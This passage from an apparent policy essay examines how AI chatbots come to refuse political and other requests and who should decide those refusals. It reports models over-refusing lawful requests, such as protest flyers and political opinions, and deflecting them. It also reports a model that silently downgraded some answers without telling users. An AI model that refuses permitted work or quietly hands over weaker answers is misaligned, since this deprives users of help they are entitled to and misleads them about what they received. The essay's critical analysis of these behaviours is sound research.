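Refusal rates also depended on the kind of help requested. Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests for help organising people and 32.6 per cent of requests for help expressing an opinion. They refused more than half of the organising requests even when the activity supported the government. This resembles Chinese censorship of social media, which earlier research found to be harsher on collective action than on criticism. In the American models, asking for help with organising raised refusals by 7.4 percentage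 points if the cause was pro-government and by 21.8 points if it was anti-government. Concern for the user's safety would produce that pattern, because organising against a government is usually more dangerous than organising for it, but so would deference to governments.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23 per cent of political requests, for instance by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. A count of open refusals would miss these deflections.

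The experiment shows that the name of the place changes the model's answer, but Liu and colleagues cannot tell why. The cause could be the Chinese developers' fear of the regulator, safety training on other subjects that also affected answers about politics, or the training data.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a model without ordering its developers to do anything. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in six studies. In CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, they found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that shared wording with media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from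 known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, so a developer could not remove the material just by excluding official sources.

Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media 3 to 10 per cent of the time, which suggests that their training data included those phrases. To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used it to further train Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, the model described China as democratic after training on ten times as many documents, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

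The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine people who did not know the purpose of each comparison judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of cases. On questions unrelated to China, the language made no difference. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about governments with less press freedom when asked in the national language, though this result is only a correlation.

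This is good evidence that state media can change what a model says about a government. It explains the refusals the Oversight Board received less well, because the Board asked in English and Llama 4 Maverick criticised the Chinese authorities even as it refused the flyers. If training data caused those refusals, news reports about arrested protesters are a likelier source than propaganda. UC San Diego quotes Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as saying that the findings are not evidence that companies set out to please these governments.

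### A foreign law without a court

Gemini's reply about the King of Thailand is close to the worst case for people who want legislatures and courts to decide what models refuse. The model cited a law, but no judge had heard the Australian user's side or decided that the law applied to her. The reply is also a warning to people who want models to follow the law in general. Developers would have to teach a model which country's law applies, or it might enforce the strictest one in its training data.

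Ministers' accountability to voters does not help this user either, because she cannot vote in Thailand. An Australian regulator could do more for her if it had the power to demand records that the Board could not see.

Nobody has shown that a government ordered any of the American models' refusals, and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash made every flyer. But a company's policy can lead a model to follow a state's preferences without an order. For example, a company might tell its reviewers to mark down answers that could get somebody arrested. That rule is humane and names no country, but the more critics a government arrests, the more criticism the model will refuse to write. The Board had turned off the cloud providers' optional filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves, and products built on those models would inherit them.

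Open weights do not solve the problem for most users. Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models are open-weight, yet each refused at least 30 per cent of the requests about restrictive places. A setting that lets users state their location and accept any risk might help more, for example when someone in Brisbane wants to mock Xi Jinping.

### People who live under these laws

A flyer that is harmless in Brisbane could send somebody in Bangkok to prison, and some of the models' answers reflected that danger. Of the 232 answers that there were no good reasons to protest against one of the restrictive governments, 57 per cent came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 such answers about the permissive governments. A foreign student in Thailand might not know about the law and would be glad of the warning.

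But there can be good reasons for a protest even if it is dangerous. A model could include a warning when it gives those reasons or writes a flyer. A Thai activist almost certainly knows the law better than a developer in California, and may have fewer places to turn for help. The developer can reply that others are also at risk, such as a teenager who hands out the flyers without understanding the danger. That risk justifies a prominent warning, and perhaps refusal in extreme cases, but it hardly justifies refusing to write a limerick for someone in another country.

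A company that feels obliged to obey such a law could apply it only to users in that country. The Australian would then get her flyer, though the Oversight Board would still object, because it regards these laws as violations of international human rights law even within the countries that pass them.

### Records that would show the cause

The earlier refusals may have been meant to protect someone in China. Researchers could test this explanation without any company's help by repeating the Board's requests and stating where the user and the protest are. If models readily make a flyer against Xi for a rally in Brisbane, the explanation is probably right.

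Assessing the other explanations requires information from developers, who have said little so far. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the companies she asked about the Board's study did not immediately reply. When Osmonbekov asked a month later, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

Testing the role of training data would require a developer to disclose what the data contains, as the *Nature* researchers urge in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). The developer could also repeat their Llama experiment and measure refusals. It would train one copy of a small model with reports of arrested protesters and another without them, then give both the same safety training. If only the first copy refused requests for flyers about Thailand, the reports would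 be the cause.

Measuring refusal rates on the same matched requests at each stage of a model's development would show when the gap appeared. If it appeared when reviewers began ranking answers, the next step would be to read the instructions they were given and a sample of their rankings. Instructions that mention the safety of protesters would suggest a different motive than legal advice about sales in Saudi Arabia would.

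If companies published a dated record of every official request, including informal requests and those they turned down, outsiders could look for government pressure by checking whether refusals about a country rose soon after its officials made contact. The record would not include cases where a company guessed what a government wanted and acted without being asked. The company's internal instructions would be better evidence of those.

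## How the judgment could be divided and checked

Legislatures, regulators, developers and users are good at different things, so each could decide about different harms. A legislature might decide which pictures of real people a model must refuse to make, while adults choose for themselves what fiction to read. The division should depend mainly on who would suffer the harm and whether anyone could undo it.

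### Four requests and four deciders

A woman in Brisbane asks an AI model for a flyer criticising the King of Thailand. A man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a sexualised version of it. An adult asks for an explicit story about invented characters. A biologist asks for a laboratory method that could help to develop a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

How fast a decider can act and who can appeal depend little on the request.

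| Decider | How fast it can change what a model refuses | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature and courts | Months or years | The developer, against a fine or the law itself; users and victims only if a law lets them sue |
| Ministry or regulator | Days for a warning, months for a formal decision | The developer, in court; other people rarely |
| Developer | About a day for a filter, longer for a trained refusal | Usually nobody |
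| User | At once | The user can change the setting back; other people have no say |

The likely mistake also depends on the request. Each cell below lists that mistake, followed by the people it would harm.

| Request | Legislature and courts | Ministry or regulator | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyer against Thailand's king | Model applies Thai law by mistake: the protester | Officials protect relations with Thailand: the protester | Needless caution: the protester | Little risk in Brisbane: anyone who takes the flyer to Thailand |
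| Sexualised picture of a real woman | Legal definition misses some pictures: the woman | Officials act after pictures have spread: the woman | Weak safeguards, as with Grok: the woman | User ignores her lack of consent: the woman |
| Explicit story for an adult | Vague obscenity law covers too much: the reader | Officials impose their own taste: the reader | Refusal protects the company's reputation: the reader | Child gets past the age check: the child |
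| Laboratory method | Law omits a new danger: the public | Officials delay useful research: scientists and patients | Filter stops harmless work: scientists and patients | Attacker turns the refusal off: the public |

The request for the picture is the easiest to assign, because letting users decide would leave the decision to the man the colleague needs protection from. A legislature should therefore define which pictures are forbidden, as the EU has done, and a regulator should check that developers' safeguards work.

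The adult who wants the explicit story should decide whether the model writes it. The main danger is that a child gets past the age check, so the legislature could set how reliable that check must be.

The flyer is lawful in Australia, and Australian voters can change the law if they dislike it. Nobody else has much of a claim to forbid it. But the law doesn't help the woman in Brisbane if the developer can still refuse to write her flyer. The division would need a rule against refusing lawful political speech. In the United States, such a rule might violate the developer's right to free speech, so it would probably have to be a voluntary promise there.

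The laboratory method is the hardest case, because a wrong answer could kill strangers and a wrong refusal could delay a treatment. The developer has to act first, since it sees new ways of getting round its filters before anyone else does. But RefusalBench showed that developers' judgments vary greatly. A regulator with its own biologists could publish a list of dangerous agents and techniques, and developers could give fuller access to scientists whose institutions vouch for them. Checking the person is more reliable than guessing from the request, though it would shut out capable researchers without an institution.

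### Telling users about a refusal

Users can object to a refusal only if they know about it. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, that would silently downgrade some requests for help with developing advanced AI. The company disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic had written in its constitution that Claude should not pass off a watered-down answer as a full one.

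AI researchers protested, and within days Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to a less capable model, and businesses using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic explained that visible safeguards "can be probed" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*) and so have to be robust, which takes time, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and still catch their targets. The company conceded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

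The danger of probing is mainly a reason to leave details out of refusal messages. An attacker learns little more from being told that a biology filter stopped the request than from the refusal itself, but if he is told that the request named a listed toxin, he knows which word to change. Anthropic's filters for biology and cybersecurity, where probing is presumably most dangerous, were already visible.

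A short notice can also obscure a developer's mixed motives. Anthropic gave two grounds for the Fable 5 safeguard. Its terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems, and it did not want to help America's adversaries catch up. A researcher who learns only that a safeguard stopped the request cannot tell whether the reason was national security or Anthropic's commercial interest. A clearer notice would not resolve Willison's objection, because he would prefer Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

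The Oversight Board recommends a more specific notice, so that users learn whether a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure affected the answer, and which country was involved. Meta has done something similar for posts since 2024, telling users when it removes their content because of a government request.

A developer can do this fairly easily for a filter, because software can record which filter stopped the request, but a trained refusal leaves no such record. Gemini's reply about Thailand's lèse-majesté laws looks much like the notice the Board wants but may not give the real reason. The notice should come from the developer's records, not from the model. If no filter or legal order was involved, the developer could say so and admit that it does not know why the model declined.

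### Complaints about a trained model

Anthropic already lets people appeal when it bans their accounts, but it lists no appeals against refusals. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6 per cent of the appeals (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). In the second half of 2024 it received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or 4.2 per cent (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025). Reviewers are now finding thousands of mistakes, and the rate may have risen because Anthropic is banning more people wrongly or because it is reviewing appeals more generously.

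It is less clear whether users in the European Union can challenge a refusal. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions", but it does not explain whether these include refusals. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and that the protections trained into Claude apply to the other features too. People who think ChatGPT has produced illegal content can report it through OpenAI's form and may get it removed. The Act does not require a form for people whose requests were refused.

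A complaint about a refusal is harder to act on than one about a ban. Anthropic can restore an account, but it cannot easily remove one refusal from a trained model, because the same training shapes the answers to many other requests. The reviewer should first repeat and reword the request, in case the refusal was a fluke. If a filter caused the refusal, engineers can adjust the filter. If training caused it, the reviewer could send the user an answer from another model and add the request to the tests for the next version.

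The number of complaints could be manageable. A chatbot that receives a billion messages a day and wrongly refuses one in a thousand would make a million wrongful refusals a day. If one in a thousand of those refusals led to a complaint, and each complaint took ten minutes to review, about 21 full-time reviewers could handle them. If the rate were instead about 3.5 per cent, the rate at which people whom Anthropic has banned complain, the company would need about 730 reviewers. A company with that many users could afford either number, and could save money by reviewing similar complaints together.

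### Government requests, refusal rates and outside tests

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on government requests for users' data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported two requests for content and 20 for other data in the second half of 2025. These figures do not show whether any official asked either company to make a model refuse more.

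OpenAI says it received no orders from EU member states in 2025 to act against illegal content or provide information. That count includes only binding orders under the Digital Services Act, so it would exclude informal requests, such as a phone call from a minister.

Companies can choose to disclose informal requests. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). That request was about who could use the models, but a developer could announce a request about refusals in the same way.

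The Oversight Board wants developers to publish their responses to all government requests that affect a model's answers, from training until after release. It also wants each company to publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law, check every stage of development for copied speech restrictions, and explain its safety measures to the businesses that build on its models. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that this advice is less detailed than what the Board often gives Meta. Meta must respond to the Board's recommendations about its platforms, but OpenAI and Google can ignore its advice on AI models.

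Secrecy laws would leave gaps in any such record. India, for example, keeps its blocking orders confidential. Where the law allows, a developer could at least list the countries whose laws prevent it from reporting.

Published refusal rates would help users compare models. Reflection has published detailed rates for Beam, while Anthropic's transparency page has none for Claude. Outsiders can also measure refusal rates. Dai and colleagues post new results from their test on a public website every two weeks, so a developer cannot pick only its best month's results for publication. Because an overall rate can hide failures in a field like protein design, developers should report rates by subject, for both harmless and harmful requests. Testers should also keep some of their questions secret, because a company could train its model to pass a test it has seen.

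Measuring how often a model refuses does not explain why it refuses. In 2025 Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that none of the eight companies they examined disclosed its training data or how it trained its model on preferred answers. Suzor wants independent experts to assess models continuously. Experts who saw a company's internal records might learn how to evade a biology filter. The company could reasonably vet them and keep such details confidential, but it should not be able to suppress a conclusion because it is embarrassing.

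### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers have also experimented with letting the public help to write the rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers came from Anthropic and a group called the Collective Intelligence Project. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and software sorted them into two groups with different opinions. The researchers then scored each rule by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree with it:

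score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree with a rule, it scores 0.72 and just misses the effective cut-off of 0.723. A rule that 99 per cent of one group and half of the other support scores only 0.495. This scoring method prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also leaves out the rules on which the groups disagree, which are usually the ones at issue in disputes over refusals.

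About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other on all nine measures of a standard test, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

The public's rules had a mixed effect on refusals. Huang and colleagues think the public's model declined to give political opinions more often. But it explained why the moon landing was real, a question the other model refused to answer. The participants also did not say what the model should do when two of their rules conflicted, so the model had to decide that itself.

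For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt in a series. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate support for the Spec, because OpenAI had earlier trained the model on data about human preferences. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

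OpenAI's staff then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company points out that participants judged erotica, for example, without weighing children's safety or users' emotional dependence. That is a good reason for caution, but OpenAI could have put those concerns to the participants and asked again. It also did not check its final proposals with them.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used criteria that the participants had rated or written to study why they preferred some answers. In one prompt, a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants favoured warning him about the law and objecting to discrimination. The criterion that the model should help as long as its advice was lawful got a negative rating. This is only slight evidence against a rule of answering every lawful request, because some criteria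 had only one rater. When the researchers used the criteria to score pairs of new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring one only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

In both companies' experiments, researchers chose the participants and decided how to use their views, so the participants were consulted but did not share authority. A legislature could go further by appointing a citizens' panel and requiring developers to adopt its proposals or publish reasons for rejecting them. Such a panel would be well suited to choosing the default settings for explicit fiction, but poorly suited to judging the flyer about Thailand, because a dissident's right to criticise a king should not depend on whether most people approve.

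### The case against dividing authority

Some requests are hard to sort by type. An explicit story about a real colleague is both fiction and an attack on her, and a protest flyer might contain a sexual caricature of the king. The developer's software has to classify each request before anyone else sees it, so developers might keep most of their power under any division. Users would also learn to describe their requests as whichever type had the loosest rules. A single decider would still have to tell such requests apart, but misclassifying one would not put it under the wrong authority.

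Several deciders may also refuse more requests than one would. Suppose that each of the four wrongly objects to 5 per cent of harmless requests, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If only one of them decides each request, the model refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests. If any of them can block an answer, it refuses 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. Multiple vetoes also catch more harmful requests, which may justify them for requests about pathogens but not for low-risk requests such as poems. A law that divides authority should therefore specify who has the final word on each type of request, as well as who may object.

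People would also be tempted to stretch the boundaries. Officials could call a flyer a threat to public order, and a company could describe a commercial restriction as a matter of national security. Courts could enforce the boundaries, but only slowly and only if somebody had grounds to sue.

When several parties decide what a model refuses, each can blame another. If a user complains about a refusal, the developer might blame a regulator, which might in turn blame a statute. The developer should therefore have to accept every complaint and pass on those about a law or an official order, so that the user does not have to work out who made the decision.
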